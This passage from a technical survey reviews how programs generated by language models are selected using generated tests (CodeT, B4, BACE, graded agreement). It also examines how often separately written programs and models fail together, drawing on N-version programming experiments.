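| Perfect choice among the ten | 87.3% | 70.4% |

Symbolic partitioning clearly outperforms CodeT when it includes the example filter, but the two perform about equally without it. CodeT did not have this filter, so most of the advantage seems to come from the filter rather than from the more exact comparison of programs. Symbolic partitioning still needs less compute. It took about 21 minutes on a desktop processor for all of HumanEval+, while writing CodeT's tests took about three hours on a data-centre GPU.

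The examples also made the vote go wrong less often. Cho and colleagues counted the cases where the model had written at least two correct programs but the largest group was mostly faulty. On HumanEval+, the filter cut these from 64 to 35 out of 970. The counts are low partly because they exclude misreadings that leave fewer than two correct programs. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't expose a mistake that most of the programs share.

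### Using the chosen program to filter the tests

Agreement can also be used to filter the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh et al., 2026) describes ConVerTest, a method for producing a test suite without a reference solution. The model drafts test scenarios, completes each one several times and keeps the most common completion. Separately, it writes several programs and revises each by answering questions about possible mistakes. ConVerTest then scores groups of programs as CodeT did, multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs in the group. It treats the winning program as correct and discards every test that this program fails.

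The researchers tried this on difficult tasks from BigCodeBench and on LBPP, a set of hand-written Python problems. They called a test valid if a reference solution passed it.

| Task set | Model | Valid tests before | Valid tests after | Valid tests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | GPT-5-mini | 72% | 86% | 5% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | 76% | 91% | 9% |
| BigCodeBench | Gemma (12B) | 51% | 90% | 10% |
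| LBPP | GPT-5-mini | 77% | 84% | 4% |
| LBPP | Qwen3-Coder | 73% | 88% | 7% |
| LBPP | Gemma (12B) | 53% | 84% | 11% |

The filter removed most of the wrong tests and few of the valid ones, and the tests' ability to catch planted faults fell by at most two points. This is an improvement for someone who wants a regression suite or tests to show another programmer.

The suite is much less useful for checking the program that ConVerTest chose. That program passes the final suite by construction, so passing it adds no evidence of correctness beyond the vote that selected the program. Every valid test that the filter discarded would have exposed a fault in the program. Between 9% and 16% of the tests in the final suites are wrong, and the program passes those too. CoverAgent's filter had the same effect, but it accepted whatever program it received, whereas ConVerTest at least picks the best-supported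 one.

Taherkhani and colleagues examined 100 invalid tests. Of these, 28 checked for behaviour that nobody had requested, 19 called a library function incorrectly, 15 were based on a misunderstanding of the request's logic, and 12 came from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. The researchers argue that carefully revised programs will fail tests that contain invented requirements. That should hold when the invented requirement appears only in the test. Ambiguous descriptions are harder to handle, because the programs may follow the same reading as the tests.

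### Which recent models still gain

Selection by agreement still helps some recent models, but not reliably. These are Cho and colleagues' LiveCodeBench results for four models that can reason before answering, again with ten programs per problem.

| Model | One program at random | CodeT | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 73.3% | 83.4% | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 87.8% | 96.6% |
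| Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 75.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0% | 83.2% | 92.2% |

Phi-4-reasoning gained ten points and gpt-oss-20b five, while the two Qwen models gained almost nothing even though a better choice was available. For Qwen3-14B, CodeT scored the same as a random pick with both five and twenty programs. We would expect this if the tests almost never separated the programs, since CodeT then puts them all in one group and picks any of them. Symbolic partitioning without the examples did only slightly better, at 83.8%.

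On very hard problems, the size of a group may be a poor indicator of whether its programs are correct. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 programs for each part of the six problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest with a maximum score of 600. They grouped programs that gave identical outputs on 100 generated inputs and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

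| How the programs were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 300 |
| Longest reasoning first | 277 |
| Largest groups first, longest reasoning within each | 300 |
| Groups whose outputs most programs shared | 314 |
| Groups that won the most comparisons judged by the model | 447 |

Ranking by group size did no better than chance. When few of the programs are correct, the largest groups mostly contain programs that make the same mistake. The score rose to gold-medal level only when the model compared pairs of programs from different groups and judged which was better. The same model had written the programs, so its judgments were not independent of them, but reading two conflicting solutions gave it information that group size doesn't provide.

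*ExPairT-LLM* (2025) likewise replaces the vote with pairwise questions to a model, about 26 per task. On every dataset and model in its comparison, it reports better choices than CodeT and B4, a Bayesian scoring rule that Cai later reanalysed.

None of these experiments includes the leading closed models of 2026. When a model almost always solves a task on its first attempt, choosing among several programs can improve little, so any benefit would have to come from harder tasks, where correct programs are less common and expected outputs are harder to get right. On those tasks, disagreement among the programs could still be a useful warning that the answer is uncertain.

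Kadam (2026) argues in *Beyond Passing Tests* that researchers should compare any technique for improving code with repeated sampling that uses the same amount of computing, because much of the reported gain over a single program comes from the extra computing. More samples can also lead to worse choices if the selection rule is a poor guide to correctness. In Kadam's experiments with two of Google's Gemma models, a rule that ranked programs with a code-quality analyser chose correct programs less often as the number of samples grew.

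## Selection rules that treat both code and tests as unreliable

CodeT's score increases with agreement, but it doesn't measure how likely the chosen programs are to be correct. We can instead treat selection as inference. Given a table showing whether each program passes each test, we infer which programs and tests are most likely to be correct.

### How B4 scores a group of programs

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, build such a method on three assumptions:

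1. At least one program is correct, all correct programs pass the same tests, and a test is right exactly when the correct programs pass it.
2. Whether a program is correct is independent of whether a test is right.
3. Whether a program passes a test depends only on whether that program is correct and that test is right. Results for other programs and tests make no difference.

These give the probability of a pass in each kind of cell:

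| | Right test | Wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong program | θ₁ | θ₀ |

The rates θ₁ and θ₀ correspond to a and b in CURE's condition for useful tests. Both are unknown, as are the shares of programs and tests that are correct, so B4 averages over the possible values of all four, weighted by prior beliefs about them. It assumes that θ₀ is close to zero, because a wrong program passes a wrong test only if both contain the same mistake, and it treats all values of θ₁ as equally likely. It also expects most programs and tests to be correct, which favours large consensus sets. On HumanEval, with programs and tests from five models, most measured values of θ₀ were near zero, and those of θ₁ were spread fairly evenly.

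Ten programs and eight tests could be right or wrong in 2¹⁸ combinations, or 262,144. The first assumption removes most of these, because all the correct programs must belong to one consensus set. B4 therefore scores each set as if everything in it were right and everything outside it were wrong:

score = B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β₀) × B(nₓ + α, N − nₓ + 1) × B(n_y + α, M − n_y + 1)

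Here B is the Beta function, which for whole numbers is B(u, v) = (u − 1)!(v − 1)!/(u + v − 1)!. The consensus set contains nₓ of the N programs and n_y of the M tests. For programs outside the set, m₁ cells pair them with tests inside it, and n₁ of those cells are passes. Another m₀ cells pair them with tests outside it, and n₀ of those are passes. The settings β₀ and α control how strongly B4 assumes that θ₀ is small and that consensus sets are large.

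The number n₀ counts coincidences, in which a wrong program passes a wrong test. With a large β₀, B4 mostly picks the group that requires the fewest. To see the effect, take the "same characters" task again, with six programs that wrongly count letters, three that correctly compare sets, one that crashes, and three tests that both groups pass. The other five tests vary:

| Effective tests | Misguided tests | Coincidences if the faulty group were right | Coincidences if the correct group were right | B4, β₀ = α = 10 | B4, β₀ = 10,000 and α = 1,000 |
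|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 | faulty | correct |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 6 | faulty | correct |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 12 | faulty | faulty |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 | faulty | faulty |

The last column uses one of the settings from the paper's main experiments, and its choices match those of CodeT's square-root rule. With the weaker settings, which come from the paper's simulations, B4 picks the faulty group even when no test is misguided. Under the third assumption, six wrong programs are unlikely to have identical results, so B4 counts their agreement as evidence that they are correct, and only a strong prior that θ₀ is small outweighs that evidence.

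### When B4 beats simpler counts

Chen and colleagues also used their model to work out when the simpler rules fail. Picking the program that passes the most tests becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows. But if the number of wrong programs grows while the tests stay the same, one of them will eventually pass as many tests as a correct program by luck. CodeT improves with more programs if enough of them are correct, and gets worse if too few are.

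B4 should therefore help most where correct programs are scarce. It outperformed both rules in every simulation, but the simulated data followed B4's assumptions, so the results on real tasks are better evidence. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each rule chose a correct program, counting only tasks that had both correct and incorrect programs. For B4, it gives the range across three settings.

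| Model and tasks | Random | Most tests passed | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 32.5 | 28.6 | 51.5 | 56.8–58.0 |
| Codex, HumanEval | 39.2 | 57.8 | 71.7 | 70.6–73.1 |
| Deepseek-Coder, HumanEval | 65.3 | 58.2 | 79.2 | 78.5–80.5 |
| Codex, APPS competition | 7.9 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 23.1–25.2 |

Across all models and task sets, B4 improved on CodeT by an average of 6% to 7.5% in relative terms, and by 10% to 12% on tasks where fewer than half the programs were correct. The paper's headline 50% gain comes from the hardest APPS tasks, where the success rate rose from 16% to 24%. The models tested are old. The best value of β₀ also differed between task sets, so a user would have to choose it without knowing which programs are correct.

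### What a shared misreading does to the assumptions

A shared misreading breaks the second assumption, because the same wording makes both programs and tests more likely to be wrong. It also breaks the third, because programs that misread the request in the same way pass the same tests, but B4 counts each of them as separate evidence.

The belief that θ₀ is small then favours the wrong programs. In the last row of the "same characters" table, six of the seven wrong programs pass every misguided test, so θ₀ is 86%, whereas its expected value under B4's stronger settings is about 0.01%. CodeT's simple product favours the faulty group by 36 to 15, and B4's score, read as odds, favours it by more than 10⁴⁰ to 1. A high B4 score therefore does not show how much confidence the chosen program deserves.

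Chen and colleagues acknowledge that misreadings can raise θ₀, but argue that the benefits of their prior outweigh this. They suggest that frequent misreadings call for a larger β₀, but under their formula a larger β₀ means assuming that coincidences are even rarer. A smaller β₀ would describe the misreading better, but B4 still picks the faulty group when β₀ is 10.

The first assumption can fail too, for instance when a request leaves a detail open and two acceptable programs handle it differently. Cai examined 1,345 tables of results saved by CoSPlay, the method that revises programs and tests together. In 156 of them, two programs passed all the available trusted tests but got different results on the generated tests. Some of these programs may have been wrong, because each table had at most eight trusted tests.

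### Does exact inference choose better programs?

To simplify its calculations, B4 also treats all the programs in a group as right or wrong together, although one might be wrong and have passed the same tests by luck. It also looks for the most probable overall explanation of the table, which might not include the program most likely to be correct. Cai derived an exact formula for each program's probability of being correct under B4's model, then checked whether using it changed which program was chosen.

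With three standard settings, the choice did not change in any of 2,421 comparisons on existing tables of results or 4,035 on the CoSPlay tables. Cai then tried 80 combinations of prior settings on the CoSPlay tables, for 107,600 comparisons. The choice changed in 85 of them. Success rates improved in four of those, fell in five and stayed the same in 76.

The exact calculation can change which program is selected without improving the result. In one such case, a contest problem had 16 candidate programs, of which one passed all 15 generated tests and 12 passed only one test. B4's usual score slightly favoured the program that passed everything, while the exact calculation slightly favoured the group of 12. All 16 programs failed at least one trusted test, so both choices were wrong. In 774 of the 1,345 CoSPlay tables, no program passed all the trusted tests, so no selection rule could have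 picked one that did.

Cai concludes that choosing better requires different prior beliefs or new evidence. Cai relied heavily on OpenAI's coding assistant Codex for the analysis and had not yet released the code, but did check the formulas against exhaustive calculations on small tables. The analysis also keeps B4's assumptions, so it can't measure how much allowing for shared mistakes would help.

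### Graded agreement between programs

Menet and colleagues compare selection rules as different ways of estimating the probability that a program is correct. One estimate is the share of other programs that behave the same way, and another is the share of generated tests that the program passes. CodeT multiplies the two. If a model's beliefs about code and tests were consistent, both estimates would work equally well, but the test-based estimate did better in the experiments.

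Agreement between programs can be exact or graded. An exact rule treats two programs as equivalent only if they have the same result on every test, while a graded rule treats programs that agree on nine tests out of ten as 90% similar.

The exact rule discards information and is much noisier than the graded one. Suppose two programs agree on 80% of all possible tests, and we run ten at random. The graded estimate averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The exact estimate is 1 if the programs agree on all ten tests, which happens 11% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The signal-to-noise ratio (the squared mean divided by the variance) is 40 for the graded estimate and 0.12 for the exact one. Menet and colleagues prove that with m independently drawn test suites, the graded ratio is at least m² times the exact one.

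Graded rules usually chose better programs too. On tasks using Qiskit, a library for quantum programming, GPT-OSS-120B wrote ten programs and ten test suites per task. A randomly chosen program was correct 42.0% of the time.

| Basis for the choice | Exact | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other programs | 47.7% | 47.1% |
| Generated tests passed | 48.5% | 54.1% |
| Both, as in CodeT | 51.3% | 54.1% |

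For tests, the exact rule counts the suites that a program passes in full, and the graded rule measures the share of tests it passes. With Qwen3-235B, a newer model, the graded test rule chose a correct program 63.2% of the time on the Qiskit tasks, compared with 60.6% for B4, which uses a more elaborate calculation. The graded rule also beat B4 on difficult BigCodeBench tasks and did about as well on LeetCode programming puzzles.

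An estimate can be less noisy without being more accurate. On all three task sets, the exact test count ranked programs slightly more accurately than the graded one, and Menet and colleagues attribute the graded rule's better choices to its lower noise. If most programs share a misreading, graded agreement only measures their similarity more precisely.

### The limit set by an ambiguous request

Menet and colleagues also studied what happens when a model revises its programs and tests using the results of running them. Running code teaches the model how a library behaves, but can't reveal what an ambiguous request meant. In their simplified theory, the expected success rate after T rounds is roughly

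best possible rate − Δ − c/√T

The last term shrinks as the model learns from the results. Δ, which they call the irreducible regret, is the part of the shortfall that running more code cannot remove. They estimated it by comparing Qwen3-235B's performance using its own tests with that using the official ones.

| Task set | First round | Ten rounds, own tests | Ten rounds, official tests | Estimated Δ, in points |
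|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, hardest tasks | 33.4% | 33.1% | 63.8% | 30.7 |
| Qiskit tasks | 53.0% | 56.2% | 72.3% | 16.1 |
| LeetCode | 24.7% | 72.1% | 72.1% | about 0 |

LeetCode problems usually come with worked examples, which the other two sets mostly lack. When the researchers added examples and a description of the official tests to the Qiskit tasks, the gain over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

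The estimates of Δ probably overstate the harm from ambiguity, though, because the official tests were also used for grading and the model could adjust its program to them directly. Skill at writing tests also matters, since GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 gained almost nothing from their own tests, although they worked from the same requests.

In practice there are no official tests to compare with, so Menet and colleagues propose estimating Δ from how often a model's recent programs disagree. The estimates were 27.1 points for BigCodeBench and 11.7 for Qiskit, both somewhat too low. Like ClarifyGPT's check, this method can't detect a misreading of the task that every program shares.

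### Why the table alone can't settle the matter

As the CodeT examples showed, swapping the labels "correct" and "faulty" doesn't change any result in the table. Suppose five programs pass only tests 1 to 4 and five others pass only tests 5 to 8. Both groups have the same number of programs and pass the same number of tests, so neither count gives a reason to prefer one group. More computation on the same table can't separate them, so choosing between them requires information from outside it.

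When the groups differ in size, selection rules usually favour the larger one. This choice also depends on a prior belief, CodeT's assumption that faulty programs rarely agree with each other.

Cai gives a formal example with two tests and two possible situations. With one choice of numbers, they look like this:

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| The two tests | both right | both wrong |
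| Correct programs | 96% | 1% |
| Chance that a wrong program passes each test | 50% | 99% |
| Programs that pass both tests | 97% | 97% |
| Programs that pass only the first | 1% | 1% |
| Programs that pass only the second | 1% | 1% |
| Programs that pass neither | 1% | 1% |

Situation B resembles a widespread misreading, in which nearly every program makes the same mistake as the tests. A and B produce tables with the same probabilities, however many programs we generate. A rule that succeeds in A by choosing programs that pass both tests must therefore fail in B, where the correct programs pass neither. No rule can guarantee a success rate above about one half in both. B4's usual prior strongly favours A, which is sensible for most requests but would be wrong for one that misleads almost everyone.

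A single anchor can settle the question if the groups disagree on it, as they do on "aab" and "abb" in the "same characters" task. An anchor with the inputs "abc" and "cab" and the expected output "true" doesn't help, because both groups pass it.

### How BACE uses anchors

Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, put anchors into a method that revises programs and tests over ten rounds. The anchors are the one to three worked examples in each problem statement, and BACE never changes them. Every program and generated test starts with a belief, or estimated probability of being right, of 0.2. Each round updates these beliefs in three steps:

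1. Update the programs from their results on the anchors.
2. Update the generated tests from the programs that pass or fail them, giving more weight to programs with higher beliefs.
3. Update the programs from the generated tests, using the beliefs those tests had at the start of the round.

BACE then alternates between writing new programs and writing new tests, favouring parents with a higher estimated probability of being correct. Unlike B4, it allows a correct program to pass a wrong test, with probability 0.1. It assumes that a wrong program passes a right test with probability 0.2 and a wrong test with probability 0.25, so wrong programs pass tests by coincidence far more often under its assumptions than under B4's.

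Passing an anchor multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/0.2, or 5, which raises a belief of 0.2 to 0.56. Failing one reduces the belief to zero. The odds that a generated test is right rise almost fourfold if a program with a belief of 0.56 passes it, and fall by a fifth if a program that failed an anchor passes it.

The next table shows the first two steps for the "same characters" task, with six letter-counting programs, three set-comparing programs and one that crashes. The updates are full-strength, although BACE can also use smaller ones.

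| Anchor | Belief in letter-counting programs | Belief in set-comparing programs | Belief in each misguided test | Belief in each effective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| ("abc", "cab"), expect "true" | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| ("aab", "abb"), expect "true" | 0 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The anchor that separates the correct programs from the faulty ones reverses the result, even though the faulty programs are in the majority. The anchor that both groups pass is worse than no anchor, because it makes the faulty programs more credible, which in turn makes the misguided tests they pass more credible. Like B4, BACE counts six copies of one mistake as six separate pieces of evidence.

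Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems. With GPT-5-Mini, BACE solved 71.3%, compared with 50.0% for a single direct attempt and 67.5% for CodeSIM, a method that plans and debugs with the worked examples but generates no tests. In a later comparison averaged over three runs, BACE led CodeSIM by 2.5 points.

They also switched anchoring off for the 37 hard problems, using the same model:

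| Method | Hard problems solved, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 10 |
| AgentCoder, which treats generated tests as correct | 13 |
| BACE without anchoring | 14 |
| CodeSIM | 17 |
| BACE with anchoring | 19 |

Removing anchoring lowers the share of problems solved from 51.4% to 37.8%, a difference of five problems. Silva and Perera conclude that anchors are essential for preventing programs and tests from drifting towards shared mistakes. The effect is in the same direction as CodeT's large gains from worked examples, but five problems are few, and the paper doesn't report how much this comparison varies over repeated runs. The experiment also doesn't show whether the benefit came from passing beliefs between programs and tests or just from rejecting programs that failed an example.

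BACE can also find inputs that would make better anchors. When two programs pass and fail the same tests, it writes a script to search for inputs on which their outputs differ. It adds both outputs as competing tests, at least one of which must be wrong, and uses its updates to choose between them. If both programs pass the anchors, that choice again depends on which group has more support. A person who knows the intended output for such an input could settle the choice by providing it.

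## How often separately generated programs fail together

CodeT and B4 both rely on the assumption that faulty programs rarely make the same mistake. Engineers tested a similar assumption decades before language models wrote code. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, several teams each write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system returns the majority answer.

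Suppose three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, and a majority vote decides the output. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about 0.03% of inputs (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³), so the vote cuts failures by a factor of more than 30. If all three versions fail on the same inputs, the failure rate stays at 1%.

*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, so interest in the method stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering. Language models have made extra versions cheap, which has renewed interest in whether the versions fail independently.

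### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without communicating. The program receives radar measurements, checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial, in which all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference solution.

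Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They limited this conclusion to the programming problem they had used. The same team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in the geometric calculations.

The students hadn't seen each other's code, so they couldn't have copied the mistakes. They shared a specification and perhaps similar training, but programs can fail together even when the programmers have no misconception in common.

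### Why unequal difficulty causes joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treat the versions as a random sample of the programs that people might write for a specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on input x, which we can call the difficulty of x. Two versions drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

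P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so the first term is the prediction under independence. The second term is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In every row of the table, a single version fails on 1% of inputs, but the rows differ in how concentrated the failures are. Versions never fail on inputs not counted in the first column.

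| Inputs that can cause a failure | Chance that a version fails on such an input | Two given versions both fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.20% | 0.52% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 0.80% | 1.12% |

In the second row, voting only halves the failure rate. In the third row, voting does slightly worse than a single version because most versions are wrong on the hard inputs.

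Programs can therefore fail together more often than independence predicts even if their authors don't share a particular blind spot. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) shows how large the effect of difficulty can be. In its experiments with Hanabi, a cooperative card game, copies of a language model often made errors about the same teammate. A statistical model that used only each teammate's difficulty and each language model's accuracy predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as would occur if errors were independent.

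If two versions come from different populations of authors, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the probability that both fail exceeds the probability expected under independence by the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. This covariance is small if the two groups find different inputs difficult, and negative if inputs that are hard for one group tend to be easy for the other. This is the argument for mixing authors or methods. To find out whether shared authorship matters, we need to compare how often programs from the same model fail together with how often programs from different models do, on the same tasks.

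### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with language models in place of students. The researchers gave the original specification and 15 worked examples to five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents used 23 models in total, and each model wrote the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal.

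Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Another 12 produced no usable file, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. The researchers ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs and counted the inputs on which at least two programs failed.

| Programs | Number | Joint failures predicted under independence | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 |
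| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |

The overall count is 29.2 standard deviations above the prediction, so chance can't explain it. But the prediction assumes that each program is equally likely to fail on every input, so this test can't distinguish shared misconceptions from unequal difficulty.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of these the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That many matches is possible only if 16 of the 21 programs had identical sets of failures. These 16 included programs in all three languages and from different agent systems. Every row for a single language shows 419 joint failures, so the same 419 inputs probably account for nearly all of the overlap.

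Ron and colleagues found that one mistake caused most of these failures. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0), but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

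The researchers trace many joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake seems to come from difficulty, since it is an error in geometry that clearer wording might not prevent. A smaller group of failures involved ambiguity. The specification left open whether to compare an angle directly or through its complement, and the two methods can disagree near a threshold because the comparison allows a small tolerance.

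All 11 admitted programs from Codex, which used several versions of GPT-5, passed every test. But the experiment covers only one specification, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language. The problem has also been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions to it or discussions of it in training.

### What a three-way vote still gained

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs.

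| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They call this the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The fall in the average overstates the usual benefit, because one program caused more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for single programs is about 173, much closer to the result for voting.

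Voting protected well against that one unusually bad program, since the other two members of a group could outvote it. It didn't help when two of the three programs shared the common circle mistake. Such a group fails on all 419 inputs, however well the third program was written.

### Which kind of diversity helped

In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues compared ways of making programs diverse. They used 224 programming contest problems, after removing any too easy or too hard to show differences between programs. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, with three kinds of prompt: a direct instruction, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt.

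Every problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 tests of edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, since a sensible user would reject them too.

They then compared the tests that pairs of programs failed. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, and every test is equally likely to be among the failures, they should share

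FᵢFⱼ / T

failures on average. The score for a pair is the number of shared failures minus this expectation, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose that two programs each fail four of ten tests. We would expect them to share 1.6 failures, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so if they fail the same four tests, their score is (4 − 1.6)/0.8 = 3.

The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, the average was 3.39. The researchers conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs, but most of the rise could come from the larger number of tests. There were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and for a given correlation between two programs' failures, the score grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests.

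Pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher on ordinary tests than pairs from different models. The difference was 0.03 for pairs that shared a kind of prompt. Mixing models therefore removed some of the overlap, but most of it remained. The rest could reflect common misconceptions or tests that were hard for every model. The score can't distinguish the two because it treats all tests within a category as equally difficult.

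The researchers also simulated majority votes. For each vote, they calculated the actual gain as a fraction of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

| What the programs shared or varied | Three programs, shared | Three programs, varied | Five programs, shared | Five programs, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
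| Kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Varying the model helped most, and varying the prompt hardly at all. Voting with mixed models still achieved less than half of the possible gain, and using five programs instead of three did not increase that share. Overall, voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91.

The models' skill mattered as well as their diversity, because a weaker model can make failures more independent and still lower the quality of the result. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, and voting with five of their programs achieved 69% of the possible gain. But the most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS scored alone.

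Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. On a problem about connected regions in a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. These programs used totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored where the values were. Failure patterns can therefore make programs look more independent than they are.

Contest problems have precise specifications, so the study provides little evidence about mistakes caused by vague requests. The researchers also left out the largest models. They argue that failures would probably be even less independent in more complex software with vaguer specifications, but they did not test this.

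### Two instances of one model

Work on agents that share a task found much higher overlap. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran two instances of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on 6,000 retail and finance tasks. One agent did part of the task and passed its output to the other. A fixed program, not a model, decided whether each agent had broken a rule.

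The two agents failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time.

The second agent received the first one's output, so a bad output could have caused both failures. The 90% figure doesn't mean that a model's tests miss 90% of its faults. When agents worked on the task without seeing each other's output, the figure for two instances of the model was still about 83%. Passing on bad output therefore can't explain the whole effect, but tasks of unequal difficulty could explain part of it.

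Replacing one instance with a different model reduced the association in all three arrangements the researchers compared. Using a replacement from a different company did not consistently reduce it further. The researchers tried only one replacement from the same company and one from another, and the two differed in ability as well as origin, so this comparison is weak evidence about companies in general.

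Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) cite the 90% figure in *Bounded Loops* when discussing automatic checks on agents' work. They note that the figure compares two workers, not a worker and a checker, and they leave the independence of model-written checks as an open problem. The original experiment involved no programming. Its researchers expected the effect to have the same direction in code but made no claim about how large it would be.

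### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Two programs that fail on the same input can still give different outputs, but a faulty program passes a mistaken test only if the test expects the same wrong output. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on the same wrong answer in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, but for question answering rather than code.

Researchers collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on one and 349 on the other. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the wrong answers matched. On the smaller leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

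Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others to almost anyone, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for shared company and architecture. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions with human ratings.

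This seems to conflict with the results of Nogueira and colleagues, whose stronger models had more distinctive failures, but the two studies measured different things. A strong model may avoid the simple programming faults that weak models share, which makes its failures look unusual. On a multiple-choice test, accurate models get only a few questions wrong, and these may include trick questions or questions with a mistake in the answer key, on which we would expect the models to agree. We can't infer from either result how often the leading models of 2026 make the same programming mistake.

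*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that the number of companies or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is. It recommends measuring the models' behaviour directly.

Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, grading the others against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, much as a faulty program passes a test that contains the same error.

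### What correlated programs imply for tests

The results for programs apply most directly when a test's expected output comes from running another generated program. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, each condition is either true or false, so programs that are wrong about the same condition give the same wrong answer. If one of the 16 programs with identical failures had supplied the expected outputs for another, comparing their outputs would probably have revealed none of their errors, however many inputs were used.

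The z-score of 29.2 is strong evidence that the failures are not independent, but it doesn't measure how often a second program would be a useful check. Even there, if we check one of those 16 programs against another chosen at random from the remaining 47, there is a 57% chance of choosing one of the 27 that never failed. Such a program would expose the mistake as soon as the comparison reached one of the 419 inputs.

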